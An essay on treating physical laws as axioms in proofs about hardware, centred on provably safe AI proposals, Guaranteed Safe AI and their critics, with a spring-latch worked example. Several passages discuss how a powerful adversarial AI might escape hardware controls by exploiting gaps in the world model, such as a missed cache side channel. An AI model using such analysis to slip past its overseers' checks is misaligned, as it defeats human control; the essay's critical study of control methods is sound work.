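# Treating laws of physics as axioms in proofs about physical devices

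## What a proof about a physical device assumes

Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked or exhaustive reasoning, that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. The proof is about the model, which might be a set of equations or a circuit written in logical notation, and not about the physical object. Engineers have long used formal verification. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) gives as examples a proof that a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) translates correctly, and proofs about the arithmetic of commercial processors.

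A more ambitious use has come up in AI safety. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building advanced AI so that it provably meets requirements humans have specified, and Omohundro has argued in online comments for proofs about the hardware that AI runs on. Hardware is matter, so a proof about it must include some physics. This is appealing partly because nobody, however clever, can break a law of physics. But proofs about real devices also rest on other assumptions, such as a value for the stiffness of a spring or the voltage at which a transistor switches on, and these can be false. Readers need to distinguish these assumptions from the laws of physics to know how far to trust such a proof.

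### Proofs and proof assistants

An axiom is a statement assumed without proof. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms by fixed rules of inference, and a proof is the chain of steps from the axioms to the theorem. When the axioms concern a particular situation, people usually call them premises, assumptions or hypotheses, but the logic is the same.

Logicians call a proof valid if every step follows the rules of logic. If the premises of a valid proof are all true, its conclusion is also true, but validity doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. For example, "every copper wire conducts electricity" and "this wire is copper" together imply that this wire conducts electricity. If the wire is actually painted nylon, the argument is still valid but its conclusion is false. Someone would have to examine the wire to find the mistake, because rereading the argument wouldn't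 reveal it.

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, HOL or Isabelle, that checks every step of a proof mechanically. In Lean, the user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a core program called the kernel checks the result. The check doesn't depend on who or what found the proof, so a proof from an untrusted AI system is as good as one from a professor, provided it proves the statement the reader cares about.

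That proviso matters even in very small cases. Krippendorf and colleagues define a particle in Lean as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is greater than zero, so anyone entering a particle into the system must first show that its mass is positive. They define its kinetic energy as ½mv² and prove that this is never negative. The proof replaces the name "kinetic energy" with its formula, then uses the fact that the mass is positive to conclude that a positive number times a positive mass times a square cannot be negative. The theorem then holds for every object that fits the definition. But the definition may not suit a given particle in a laboratory, since it leaves out charge and spin and applies only at speeds far below that of light. A proof assistant can check whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the physics its author had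 in mind or whether the assumptions suit the system under study.

A formal statement can lose all its physics and still pass the proof checker. *FormalScience* (2026), a study of AI-assisted translation of scientific arguments into Lean, records several such theorems. One was supposed to derive the potential energy of an electric charge from the work needed to bring the charge in from far away, which requires integrating the electric force along a path. The Lean version contains no force and no integral. It states that q × (φ(r) − 0) = q × φ(r), and the proof just removes the zero. Another theorem replaces the operators of quantum mechanics with ordinary complex numbers, so the order of multiplication no longer matters. Both theorems are true, but a reader who saw only their names and the checker's approval would be badly misled about what they prove.

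Lean users can put a physical assumption into a proof in two ways. They can write it as a hypothesis of the theorem ("if a spring obeys this equation, then..."), or they can declare it with the axiom command, which makes Lean accept it without proof. Krippendorf and colleagues advise against the axiom command because declarations that contradict each other can undermine every later result. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that an unsafe device is safe. Contradictory hypotheses do less damage, because the resulting theorem is true but applies to no object. A careful formal proof therefore states the laws of physics as hypotheses, even though people speak of taking them as axioms.

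A proof about a physical device doesn't have to start from the most fundamental physics available, and few proofs about real devices do. The author can start from whatever equations suit the problem, even if nobody has derived them from a more fundamental theory. The result is then conditional on those equations.

### Law, device and environment premises

The premises of a safety proof about a physical device fall into three kinds. A law premise states a general law of physics, such as conservation of energy. A device premise describes one kind of device, including its structure, its materials and its measured parameters. An environment premise concerns starting conditions and outside influences, including what an adversary can do. Together they entail the safety property:

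law premises + device premises + environment premises ⇒ safety property

If the proof is valid but the device does what the proof rules out, at least one premise was false of that device at that time. An engineer looking for the false premise will check the other premises before the laws of physics.

### A mass on a spring

Omohundro uses a mass on a spring (a harmonic oscillator) to compare simulation with proof. A simulation computes the mass's position moment by moment, but it covers only one starting position and ends when the computer stops. Proving that the total energy stays constant gives limits on the motion arbitrarily far into the future, without any simulation.

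Suppose the mass and spring sit inside a latch that opens if the mass moves 1.5 cm from its resting position. The safety property is that the latch stays shut. There is no friction. The displacement is x, the speed is v, the acceleration is a and the mass is m. The spring has stiffness k = 1000 newtons per metre (N/m), and the total energy E is at most 0.05 joules (J).

Newton's second law gives the force on the mass as F = ma. Hooke's law gives the force of the spring as F = −kx, with the minus sign because the spring pulls back towards the resting position. Hence ma = −kx. The total energy is the energy of motion plus the energy in the spring:

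E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Its rate of change is v(ma + kx), and the bracket is zero by the previous equation, so E never changes. The energy of motion cannot be negative, which is exactly what the small Lean theorem established. The energy in the spring, ½kx², therefore cannot exceed E, and

|x| ≤ √(2E/k) = √(2 × 0.05 / 1000) = 0.01 m

The mass never moves more than 1 cm, so the latch stays shut with half a centimetre to spare. A heavier mass swings more slowly but no further, so this result does not depend on m.

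Newton's second law is the law premise. It applies to springs, planets and billiard balls, and although it has limits near the speed of light and at the scale of atoms, latches operate far from both. The calculation derives conservation of energy from the two force equations, so conservation is not a further premise. The proof also assumes, as an environment premise, that the energy is at most 0.05 J at the start and that no more enters later, which excludes, for example, a burglar shaking the latch.

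Hooke's law with k = 1000 N/m is a device premise, despite its name, because it comes from measurements on springs. *Force Laws*, an introductory mechanics chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes an experimenter who stretches a spring, releases the object on its end, measures the acceleration, and uses Newton's second law to calculate the force. Repeating this at many lengths shows that force is proportional to stretch, up to some maximum. Other springs behave the same way, each with its own k. Nobody can test every spring, so physicists generalise from a modest sample to all "ideal" springs, and they revise the force law if a later measurement disagrees with the prediction. *Hooke's law*, lecture notes from the University of Texas, adds that a spring stretched too far deforms permanently or breaks. This doesn't cast doubt on the laws of physics, whereas a body that violated Newton's second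 law in a laboratory would be a major discovery.

Now let the spring age. Heat or fatigue softens it until k is only 250 N/m. Suppose that the change comes just as the mass passes through its resting position, where the spring stores nothing and all 0.05 J is energy of motion. On the next swing the mass can reach

√(2 × 0.05 / 250) = 0.02 m

or 2 cm, and the latch opens at 1.5. No energy came in from outside and the mass obeyed Newton's second law throughout. The theorem is still valid, too. It concerns springs with k = 1000 N/m, and the latch no longer contains one.

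A sensible designer would have used a weaker premise. The latch works only if k is at least about 444 N/m, so the proof can assume that k is at least 500 N/m, which gives a maximum displacement of 1.41 cm. Omohundro recommends this approach in general, using a range that is certain to contain the true value and proving that the outcome is safe across the whole range. The revised theorem is an improvement because it covers springs of uneven quality and a good deal of ageing, but it still does not cover 250 N/m. The figure of 500 is also a device premise, so somebody needs evidence, from fatigue tests or the theory of metals, that it will hold for as long as the latch is in service.

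The environment premise can fail in the same way. With the original spring, the mass needs ½ × 1000 × 0.015² = 0.1125 J to reach the opening point. A burglar can open the latch by shaking it enough to add another 0.0625 J. Energy is still conserved, since the extra energy comes from the burglar's arm.

An adversary could also tamper with the spring before anyone installs it. Omohundro raises this possibility for steel beams. Mechanical engineers have good models of how beams bend, but someone who tampers with their manufacture can make those models wrong. He answers that the formal models should also cover the ways their assumptions might fail. That seems right, but a model of how the steel is made has device premises of its own, about the composition of the melt and the temperature of the furnace, and at some point someone has to check one of them with an instrument.

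### The layers of a computer

The latch needed a number for one spring. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, and nobody could reason about it by following each electron. Engineers instead use abstraction layers, each a level of description that hides the details of the level below. *Computer Engineering*, which follows a scheme that Bell and Newell published in 1971, adds that each level has its own language for the components, for the ways of combining them and for their laws of behaviour. Textbooks cut the stack in slightly different places, but from the bottom up it looks roughly like this:

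1. Quantum theory describes the energies and motions open to electrons in a crystal of silicon.
2. Semiconductor physics treats those electrons in bulk, as charge that flows through regions of silicon with different impurities.
3. A transistor model gives the current through one transistor for any set of voltages at its terminals.
4. A circuit model connects transistors, resistors and capacitors by wires, and describes voltages and currents that vary continuously.
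5. A logic gate takes in 0s and 1s, each standing for a range of voltages, and puts out a 0 or a 1 by a rule such as AND or NOT.
6. Clocked logic adds memory, in the form of registers that hold their bits from one tick of a clock to the next.
7. A processor design combines registers, adders and controllers into a machine that carries out instructions.
8. An instruction set, such as x86, lists the commands that a processor offers to programmers and the effect of each.
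9. Software is a sequence of such commands, which people mostly write in a language such as Java or C++.

A proof usually covers one layer, or two or three, and assumes how the layer beneath behaves. A proof that a program is correct assumes that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes. A proof that the processor design is correct assumes that the gates compute AND and NOT. Omohundro describes engineering models as a stack in which each layer justifies the one above it, by derivation, approximation or measurement. However it is justified, "this gate computes AND" is a device premise that summarises the behaviour of every lower layer.

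The step up to the circuit layer shows how such a premise arises. Agarwal (2007), in *Circuits and Electronics*, an introductory course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks what current flows through a light bulb. One could solve Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electricity and magnetism, for the twisted filament. Engineers prefer to represent the filament by a single number, its resistance R, and divide the voltage by it. This works only if no charge builds up inside the bulb and no magnetic flux changes outside it. Agarwal says that neither condition is true in general, and that engineers choose to deal only with components for which both hold. Given that choice, Kirchhoff's current law, the rule that the currents into any junction add up to zero, follows from conservation of charge. The rule rests partly on a law premise, that charge is conserved, and partly on a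 device premise, that charge does not build up anywhere in the circuit.

The simplification also determines which questions a proof on this layer can answer. The circuit model describes a resistor only by its voltage, its current and the ratio between them. The course slides *Introduction and Lumped Circuit Abstraction* (Agarwal and Lang, 2007) list a classroom demonstration in which a resistor explodes, and note that the model cannot predict it.

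## The proposal to ground AI safety in proof and physical law

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote *Provably safe systems* with a hostile and very capable AI in mind. Developers currently make their models safer by training them on human preferences. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate, because anyone can alter a leaked or open-source model and run it on whatever machines they can get. They therefore propose changing the machines so that no computer can run a program that breaks the rules and no DNA synthesiser can make a forbidden virus.

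In an online discussion of the paper, Omohundro wrote that he wants to build on mathematical proof and the laws of physics because they are the only two absolute guarantees. Even the most powerful AI, he argued, can't prove a falsehood or violate a physical law.

### Hardware that checks before it acts

The software half of the proposal is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will meet a formal specification when run. The other half is provably compliant hardware (PCH), which operates under rules it provably cannot break. Tegmark and Omohundro call these rules a provable contract. Secure hardware checks that an action complies with the contract before the device carries it out, much as a smart contract on a blockchain completes a transaction only when agreed conditions hold.

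Under Omohundro's proposal, a biosafety board, rather than the DNA synthesiser, would decide which sequences are harmful and cryptographically sign each one it approves. When a customer, or an AI acting for one, sends a sequence to the synthesiser, a secure chip inside would check the signature and allow synthesis only if it is valid. In a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, the secure chip would instead check for a valid safety proof attached to the program. Sensors would detect tampering and trigger the erasure of the secure chip's cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest other rules for the same hardware, such as making an AI stop working after a set date or outside a set area, or requiring it to have a steady supply of tokens from a regulator.

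Under this scheme, people would write the specification and the proof checker, and an AI would write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Nobody would have to understand what the AI wrote, because the checker would verify the proof. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof language that is about 300 lines of Python.

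They expect that the programs in use will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and another tool would turn what it had learned into ordinary code. Tegmark (2023) described a small example in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk on the paper. He and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its algorithm as Python code, and used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. The proof is about the program and contains no physics. It assumes that some computer will execute the program as written.

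### What the laws of physics rule out

Tegmark and Omohundro write that a system under a provable contract complies because it is "provably physically impossible" for it to do otherwise. They compare this to the impossibility of perpetual motion and faster-than-light travel. In his talk, Tegmark distinguished this from proof in the weak sense of persuading a judge. He wants the harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics.

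The comparison with perpetual motion is inexact because conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, whatever its design, while no law of physics rules out a GPU that runs unproven code. The GPUs in today's data centres all run such code. If a particular GPU cannot, that is because of how its transistors are arranged. The impossibility then follows from the laws of physics together with a description of the device, and it holds only while that description is accurate.

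For the synthesiser, the law premises would be equations for charge, current and the motion of fluids. The device premises would state that the chip's wiring matches its design, that its output goes high only for a valid signature, and that the reagent valves open only when that output is high. An environment premise would have to exclude a thief who opens the casing and wires a battery to the valves. The signature scheme adds an assumption from outside physics, that nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable time. Mathematicians believe this of the schemes in use but have not proved it. In the online discussion, Omohundro noted that cryptographers add such beliefs to their axioms, and that if one turned out false, many systems with security proofs might not be secure.

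The paper concedes part of the difficulty in its closing list of open problems, the seventh of which is to build a framework for provably compliant hardware (PCH). Tegmark and Omohundro write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that a key challenge is to bound the errors of that approximation and turn them into practical bounds on the behaviour of devices ranging from locks and motors to DNA synthesisers. Without those bounds, a proof about the computation puts no limit on what the device does. They also accept that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware, so the safety property has to allow for destruction, with something like a requirement that a wrecked synthesiser makes nothing.

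Ten years earlier, Omohundro (2013) had been more cautious, writing in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* that designers can constrain purely digital systems precisely, but physical systems only probabilistically. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory, for instance, so the best anyone can hope for is a stringent bound on the probability of a bad outcome. Engineers can lower that probability with redundancy. The Univac I, an early computer built from unreliable vacuum tubes, did every calculation twice on separate arithmetic units and compared the answers.

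Redundancy works well against accidents, but an intelligent adversary is harder to handle because theorems are "only as good as the models they are based on". Omohundro expected a system trying to escape its constraints to look for states in which the model was wrong. In his example from cryptography, two virtual machines, or software imitations of separate computers, ran on one physical computer. The model used to isolate them omitted the instruction cache, a small fast memory that they shared, and one machine recovered a secret decryption key from the other by observing traces in that cache.

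In 2013 he advised adding other protections to the proofs. He wanted designers to give AI systems goals that would motivate them to respect their constraints, and to have the systems shut down whenever conditions moved outside a narrow range. The 2023 paper relies much more on proof alone.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that theirs is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). Their argument begins with a theorem of Kurt Gödel and goes as follows:

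1. Any statement that is true in all models has a proof.
2. Even the largest computers have only finitely many states.
3. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
5. Therefore people need technology for which a safety proof exists.

The first step uses "model" in the logicians' sense. A logical model of a set of axioms is any collection of objects, real or imaginary, for which all the axioms are true. Most sets of axioms have many logical models. Gödel's completeness theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". It guarantees that any statement true in every logical model of the axioms can be derived from them. Equivalently, a statement that cannot be derived from the axioms is false in at least one of their logical models.

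The mass-and-spring latch shows what can go wrong at step 3. Suppose the axioms are Newton's second law, Hooke's law with some positive stiffness k, and a total energy of at most 0.05 J. The logical models include latches with every possible spring. In some of them, such as the one with k = 250 N/m, the latch opens, so it is impossible to prove from these axioms that the latch stays shut. But if the latch on the workbench has a new spring with k = 1000 N/m, it is safe, and no adversary can open it without adding energy or damaging the spring. Its safety can't be proved from these axioms because they don't specify the stiffness of its spring.

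Step 2 is meant to close such gaps, and for a purely digital machine it can. Suppose the axioms give the machine's starting state and the exact next state for every state and input. They then determine how it responds to any sequence of inputs. If no sequence leads to a forbidden state, a list of all the reachable states proves it. This works because the machine has finitely many states. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to programs with unlimited memory, so some true statements of the form "this program never does X" have no proof from a given set of axioms.

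But that proof may be far too long to write down. A kilobyte of memory holds 8192 bits and so has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A practical proof has to exploit some structure in the design, and the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee that such structure exists.

The larger problem is that "finitely many states" describes the digital abstraction. A memory cell counts as holding 0 or 1, but its voltage varies continuously, as do the chip's temperature and the charge on neighbouring wires. An attacker who heats the chip or disturbs its power supply changes quantities that the list of states leaves out. A chip described finely enough may also have finitely many states, but the digital proof worked because the designer knew the exact rule for getting from one state to the next, and nobody has such a rule for every atom of a chip and its surroundings.

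Even if step 3 were sound, it would show only that a system without a proof is unsafe. Someone deciding whether to trust a chip needs to know that a system with a proof is safe, and that holds only if the axioms are true of the chip. The aged latch opened even though it had a valid proof that assumed k = 1000 N/m.

Omohundro has since stated the theorem more carefully, as being about whatever holds in all models of a given set of axioms. He also makes a more modest argument that doesn't need the theorem. He says complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so a designer who cannot explain why a system resists attack should assume that it doesn't. This argument seems right, and it rests on long experience of insecure software, but it leaves open whether a formal proof would be enough.

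### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's replies

Doubts about whether such proofs could apply to the world predate Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. This is probably the lesser worry for ordinary hardware, since known physics has a very strong record in everyday conditions.

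Andrew Dickson raised a more general objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that mathematical proofs work on symbol systems and not on the world. He concluded that engineers will not get strong formal guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and that at best they will get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour, over short periods.

Dickson's main example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. They proved nothing about the landing, or even about whether a faulty transistor might stop the software from running. Dickson cited an analysis that attributed about 20 per cent of the total failure risk for Mars missions to software, so a perfect proof of the code would leave about 80 per cent of the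 risk unchanged. He also argued that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were within reach, someone would already be selling them.

Omohundro first replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. Engineers can write programs whose behaviour is easy to prove, despite the common objection that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt. He recommends designing physical devices the same way, so that they can be verified from the start. The signature check on the DNA synthesiser follows this advice. Dickson had pointed out that predicting the harm a virus might do would mean simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells, when the leading simulation of 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A board with a list of approved sequences makes that simulation unnecessary. The remaining proof concerns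 a chip and some valves, which is still hard, but engineers already model similar things.

Omohundro then wrote that the world has about five million bridges, and that they rarely fall down because engineers have precise design rules, tables of material properties and a good idea of where their equations apply. Someone could encode those rules in Lean and prove as a theorem that a design follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer. He expects AI to translate the textbooks and manuals into Lean.

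He also said that designers can't prevent all physical failures, though they can bound the probability of failure and limit the damage. He was discussing the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. Another participant asked how anyone could prove that a ship will not lose power. A model at the level of basic physics would be hopelessly complex. At the level of a circuit diagram the proof would be trivial, because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. The usefulness of such a proof depends on its premises about the device. Assuming that the generator never fails makes the theorem easy to prove, but no real ship has such a generator. The theorem becomes useful if it instead assumes that the generator fails with a known probability, and that probability is right.

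Dickson thought that probabilities would not help much. A synthesiser with a 1 per cent chance of producing a pathogen is not acceptable, so the bound would have to be very close to zero. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would need nearly as much modelling as one close to certainty. His point about the modelling is reasonable, but his conclusion is too broad. The latch proof is also about an approximation, and a locksmith can use it to work out exactly which spring to buy and how much shaking the latch will withstand.

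### Design rules against an adversary

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this discussion took place, objected to the bridge example. He said that design rules for bridges work when a well-meaning engineer follows them. He thought that if he were in charge of a bridge and wanted it to collapse, he could follow all the rules and still bring it down, by looking for places where they fail to capture what keeps a bridge up.

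Lean can prove that design D obeys the rules R. Concluding that the bridge will stand requires a second premise, that every structure obeying R stands. The evidence for this premise is the record of past bridges, and nearly all their designers wanted them to stand. Those bridges are therefore a small and biased sample of the designs R permits. A powerful search for a design that obeys R but fails in use would focus on the kinds of designs for which that sample provides no evidence.

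Omohundro largely agreed, writing that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand a powerful adversary and that encoding today's rules would only be the first step. The certificate would still show that somebody had followed the rules, which is useful when a contractor might cut corners. To address adversaries, he proposed another kind of proof that covers every action available to a specified class of attacker. A technique called branch and bound divides the possible actions into regions, tries to prove that no action in each region causes harm, and subdivides the regions where the proof fails. This can find weaknesses that no tester would think of. But it searches only the actions included in the model, and the model of the two virtual machines did not include a cache.

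Omohundro would treat gaps in the derivation of everyday physics in the same way as unproven mathematics. For example, to get from the motions of single particles to the behaviour of a gas, physicists assume "molecular chaos": roughly, that particles about to collide have unrelated velocities. He says that in general they can't yet justify this formally, though the experimental support is extremely good, and he would add it as an axiom. He calls doing so risky where adversaries are involved, since a powerful enough AI might arrange matter so that the assumption fails, though he doubts this will happen. Ordinary break-ins are certainly a more pressing problem, but the example shows that some law-like premises describe what matter usually does when nobody is arranging it.

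Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected to the whole strategy in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality, and he sees a substantial gap between each and the next. In his view, adding a mathematical model of the world doesn't remove the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. As an example, he notes that verifying a neural network is easier if one treats its numbers as real numbers, but a computer stores rounded approximations, and he considers conclusions that ignore the rounding irrelevant.

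He is right that this moves the problem, but moving a problem can be worthwhile. Here it replaces a vague question, "Is this latch safe?", with "Is k at least 500 N/m?", which a technician can answer with a weight and a ruler. A proof is useful when its premises are easier to check than its conclusion. That is true for a latch, but much less obviously true for a machine under attack by something cleverer than its designers.

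### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Skalse, Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, gave the programme a broader and more careful form. It argues that testing alone can't give high confidence, because an adversary may find a dangerous input that the testers missed. A guaranteed safe system needs a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects, and a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper compares this approach with bridge engineering. It reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

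*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited.
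- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification covers all possible worlds.

Level 4 comes closest to taking the laws of physics as axioms. An abstraction is sound if it allows everything the more detailed system can do, even if it also allows more. Suppose we describe the latch by only three states: the mass is within 1 cm of rest, between 1 and 1.5 cm away, or far enough out to open the latch. A description in which the mass can move between the first two states but never reach the third is sound for the original spring and energy limit. It is imprecise, since the real mass never leaves the first state, but it is enough to prove that the latch stays shut. The same description is unsound for the spring at 250 N/m, because the real mass can then reach the third state.

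A Level 4 proof would therefore connect two mathematical descriptions, a simple one and a detailed one in the language of fundamental physics. It would not connect either description to a particular physical device. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics is insufficient. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physics and must be inferred from observation. The paper also calls this approach very ambitious and expects it to require an immense amount of computation.

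Another footnote shows how uncertainty about the world model could enter the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model. Then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the bound is about 99.9 per cent after a thousand steps but only about 37 per cent after a million. A chip whose clock ticks a billion times a second takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps in a year. If each tick counts as a step, a bound of 99.9 per cent for the year requires ε to be about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. No test could measure such a small rate directly, so it would have to come from a theory of how the chip fails, which would have its own premises. ε must also hold whatever the adversary does, because a model that is wrong once in a billion ordinary steps may be wrong on every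 step that an attacker chooses.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to the objection that the world may be too complex to model. It argues that an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans only if it operates in a fairly predictable world, in which case people should be able to build accurate enough models too. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. The paper's better answer is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

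Nora Ammann, another of its authors, replied to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but a useful model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50" may be true even if nobody can predict the temperature, and that bound may be all a proof needs. Requiring a spring stiffness of at least 500 N/m uses the same method. Bounds also partly answer Dickson's worry about measuring initial conditions, since a range is much easier to establish than an exact value.

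Ammann also rejected the choice between certainty and mere estimates. A proof might establish a plain fact, such as that two subsystems never run at the same time, or an upper bound on a probability. It might also show that a calculated bound will become correct given enough computing time. As a further precaution, she would have a monitor compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more conservative controller when they diverge.

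A critic who commented below *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. Soundness alone is not enough, because a model that permits every outcome is always sound but proves nothing. The same critic liked the idea of monitoring but thought it would be pointless if one had a guarantee. That objection fails because every such guarantee has premises, and a monitor can check whether they still hold. The objection about approximations is harder to dismiss. One of Ammann's own examples of a good abstraction came from Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose developers used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat in a simulation. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she noted that it has no certified error bound.

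### Cheaper proofs and the premises that remain

David Dalrymple, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote the thesis for Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The goal is a quantified bound on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. In early 2025 one defender of the approach agreed with critics that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but said that ARIA was funding many projects that should serve as tests. He added that several researchers were deliberately working on concepts first, until AI could do more of the formalising and coding.

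The proposal's reliance on AI to prove theorems looked reasonable from the start. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and that a system from Meta reached 82.6 per cent in 2022. In 2024 Omohundro cited a forecast by specialists that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human with a PhD by 2026. Early in 2025, after OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released new reasoning models, he thought powerful and widely available theorem proving was close.

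Better provers make it easier to derive conclusions from premises. They could try thousands of designs for the latch and return a checked theorem for each, with the weakest spring that would still be safe, but none of those theorems would show that the spring in the door had softened. The other weak point is the translation from physics into formal statements. *FormalScience* found in 2026 that theorems could pass Lean's checker even when they no longer expressed the intended physics. AI can help here too, by proposing models, finding contradictions and suggesting experiments that would expose a bad assumption, but a person or machine still has to do the experiments.

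Omohundro would like a justified probability for each premise, including the laws of physics, so that engineers could judge how much to worry that an adversary will violate it. But he doesn't think the philosophical groundwork for such a number exists. Engineers can at least assess premises about devices in a more ordinary way, by asking where each one came from and how well it has held up against measurements.

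## From quantum theory to a transistor model

Omohundro wrote in the online discussion that physicists have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws, and that experiments and formal arguments ground each engineering discipline's models in those laws. The transistor is a fair test of the second claim because every modern processor is made of transistors, and physicists have studied silicon, which most transistors are made from, more thoroughly than almost any other solid.

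### Carroll's claim about the everyday world

Omohundro cited the physicist Sean Carroll for the fundamental laws. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues that physicists already have the theory that governs everyday life, which he calls the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model of particle physics, which covers all known particles and every known force except gravity, with Einstein's general relativity where gravity is weak. By "supervenes," he means that nothing in everyday life could be different unless the underlying particles or fields were different too.

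The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which is reliable up to a certain energy that physicists can estimate from its equations. Once physicists have tested such a theory throughout a range of energies, they can expect it to stay accurate there, whatever they discover outside that range. Carroll puts the upper end of the tested range at about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV) and the everyday range below 10⁹ eV. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, and electrons in a transistor typically exchange about that much. Accelerators should already have produced any particle that noticeably affects ordinary atoms.

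The claim leaves out black holes, neutron stars and the early universe. Carroll does not say that physics is nearly finished, and he does not offer a proof. The claim also does not imply that anyone can use the Core Theory to calculate how water or silicon behaves.

Habryka said he would bet against the claim at high odds. He argued that nobody can compute what the Standard Model predicts for turbulence or most manufacturing processes, so a conflict between theory and observation could go unnoticed. He compared this to Newton's theory of gravity, whose small errors looked like measurement noise until relativity explained them. But astronomers had noticed the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit more than fifty years before Einstein accounted for it, which weakens the comparison. Omohundro offered the radius of the proton as a counterexample. When measurements of it disagreed by about 4 per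 cent, physicists wrote hundreds of papers about it.

Habryka also pointed out that cosmic rays carry very high energies into everyday surroundings. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a memory chip, which violates the premise that no such particle arrives from the environment, but not any law of physics. Omohundro thought an adversary would find it hard to make high-energy particles on purpose, since the most powerful accelerator needs a ring 27 kilometres long. He proposed using the Core Theory to calculate how much time and energy an AI would need to create conditions outside the theory's range.

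*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (Adlam, 2024) raises a more philosophical doubt about whether large things must always supervene on small ones. Adlam argues that the mathematics relating different length scales in quantum field theory is mostly reversible, so it does not clearly favour the small scales. This challenges how people interpret the theory, but it gives an engineer no reason to expect a different current from a transistor. Carroll's claim is therefore probably safe enough to use as a law premise for ordinary hardware. It is harder to derive the transistor's behaviour from the Core Theory.

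### From the Schrödinger equation to electrons in a crystal

Physicists start calculations about silicon from the Schrödinger equation for electrons and nuclei, the basic equation of quantum theory at low speeds, rather than from the Standard Model. The step from the Core Theory to this equation is an approximation, not a theorem, partly because nobody has yet given the Standard Model a fully rigorous mathematical definition. But physicists can estimate the effects they leave out. For example, the simple Schrödinger equation omits an interaction between an electron's spin and its motion, which shifts some energy levels in silicon by about 0.04 eV.

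The wave function that solves the equation depends on three coordinates for every electron. A single silicon atom has 14 electrons, so a table of its wave function with only ten values per coordinate would have 10⁴² entries. A cube of silicon 20 nanometres across contains about 400,000 atoms, so the remaining steps toward a transistor model are all meant to avoid tabulating the wave function.

Physicists first treat the nuclei as fixed. A silicon nucleus is about 51,000 times as heavy as an electron, so the electrons adjust almost instantly when it moves. For molecules, mathematicians have proved bounds on the error from this approximation, which shrinks as the nuclei get heavier. For a silicon crystal, physicists usually rely on measurements and a calculation of the next correction. The nuclei vibrate even at absolute zero, which changes silicon's band gap by about 0.06 eV.

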